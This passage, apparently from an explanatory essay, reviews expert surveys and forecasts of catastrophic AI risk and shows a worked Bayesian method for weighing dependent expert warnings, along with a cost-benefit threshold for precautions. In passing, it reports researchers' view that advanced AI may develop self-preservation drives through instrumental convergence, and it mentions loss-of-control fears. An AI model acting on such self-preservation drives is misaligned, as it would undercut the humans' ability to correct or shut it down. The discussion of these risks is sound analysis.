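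Few people responded to either survey, so both may have missed people whose opinions differ from those of the respondents. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. The UCL researchers report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only about 4% of those invited were included in the results.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 specialists, found two clusters of belief. One group saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own that people could always switch off. The other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that explaining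 these ideas better would help, but some people may be unfamiliar with them because they already find the danger implausible and have little reason to read about it. The groups still had some common ground, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate them.

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questioned AI experts, superforecasters and the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

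| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Much of the dispute between founders may therefore be about how fast AI will improve rather than how dangerous very capable AI would be. The panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

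The superforecasters and the AI experts gave similar answers to a less extreme question. The superforecasters saw a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts put the chance at 62% and the public at 35%. The agreement between superforecasters and experts suggests that alarm about serious accidents isn't confined to people who build AI, though it doesn't show that either group is right.

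These surveys can't be combined into one number because they measured different things. AI Impacts counted permanent disempowerment even if nobody died, while LEAP counted only mass death, including disasters that most people would survive. UCL measured priorities, and Field mostly measured agreement with statements. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which is a policy preference rather than an estimate of risk.

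Small changes in a question's wording also affect researchers' answers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. When AI Impacts asked that year about the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events differ too little to explain a 69-year gap.

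### Adding up the testimony

One way to combine conflicting opinions is to give each a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not. If a researcher would issue a warning with probability 60% if the danger were real and 30% if it were not, the warning has a ratio of 2. A warning from a researcher who is equally likely to warn in either case has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Dismissals have ratios below 1. Goldman's tests help in choosing the ratio, since a good track record moves it away from 1 and a strong financial interest moves it closer.

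A second warning needs more care. If *D* means that the danger is real, and *A* and *B* mean that the first and second researchers warn of it, the combined ratio is:

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*A* | not *D*) × P(*B* | *A* and *D*) / P(*B* | *A* and not *D*)

The second fraction measures how much *B*'s agreement adds to the evidence from *A*. If *B* is a disciple who repeats whatever *A* says, the fraction equals 1 and *B* adds nothing. Goldman shows that it can also equal 1 when *B* doesn't always follow *A*. If *B* follows *A* 80% of the time whether *A* is right or wrong, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. *B*'s agreement adds evidence only if *B* is less likely to agree when *A* is mistaken than when *A* is right.

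In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds whenever the second fraction is exactly 1, but that may be rare among scientists, because even deciding whom to follow takes some judgement.

Most warnings are only partly independent of each other. Two days after Coxon's post, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Christiano had studied the problem for years and wasn't simply repeating Coxon. But both had seen the same break-ins, so their warnings were partly based on the same evidence.

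The following update uses invented ratios to show the method. Bayes' rule works on odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new statement multiplies the odds by its ratio.

1. A reader starts at 20%, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.
2. A warning with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.50, or 33%.
3. A second, partly dependent warning with a ratio of 1.3 raises them to 0.65, or 39%.
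4. A dismissal with a ratio of 0.71 lowers them to about 0.46, or 32%. This would fit a researcher who dismisses 50% of real dangers and 70% of unreal ones.

Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter:

| Change | After first warning | After second warning | After dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 39% | 32% |
| Start at 2% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Start at 50% | 67% | 72% | 65% |
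| Second warning independent (ratio 2) | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| Second warning a pure echo (ratio 1) | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| More reliable dismissal (ratio 0.5) | 33% | 39% | 25% |

The starting probability matters most. Someone who begins at 2% and hears all three experts should still think the danger very unlikely, unless they have reason to trust the experts much more than these ratios imply. The starting probability also has to be independent of the testimony. A reader who chose 20% because it was Bengio's estimate shouldn't then count his warning as new evidence.

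Treating dependent warnings as independent can produce absurd results. Ten warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to 99.6%. An open letter can have a thousand signatures, and counting each one as a separate warning would push the estimate even closer to certainty.

How a warning reached the reader also affects how much it is worth as evidence. Suppose a field has 20 founders, each of whom would independently warn with probability 60% if the danger were real and 30% if it were not. The probability that at least one would warn is above 99.9% in either case, so a headline that a founder has warned of the danger is, by itself, almost no evidence that the danger is real. To learn more, readers need to know how many of the 20 agree, or to have chosen a founder to listen to before knowing that founder's view.

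### When a small probability is enough

People can often decide what to do without settling on a probability. Under the rule used in the historical comparison, *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger is above *C* / (*r* × *L*). A testing requirement that costs 1% as much as the disaster and prevents half the harm is worth having if the probability is above 2%, and every final figure in the table of updates is above that threshold. A ban that costs 10% as much as the disaster and prevents a quarter of the harm needs a probability above 40%. The reader who ended at 32% should reject the ban, while the one who treated the two warnings as independent and ended at 42% should accept it. The weight a reader gives each founder therefore matters much more for the ban than for the testing requirement.

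A very small probability can matter if the harm is large enough, as LEAP's lowest figure shows. The experts gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. Catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, so the expected loss is at least 640,000 lives. A measure that reduced the risk by a tenth would save 64,000 lives on average.

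This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Both the probability of the disaster and the claim that the precaution would work need some evidence. A pause in one country might prevent little harm, or even add to the danger if a less careful rival took the lead. The assessment should also count the medicines and other benefits that people would lose or have to wait for. LeCun therefore doesn't need to show that the risk is zero to oppose a particular law. He could accept a probability of 5% and still argue that the law would sacrifice too much for the protection it gave.
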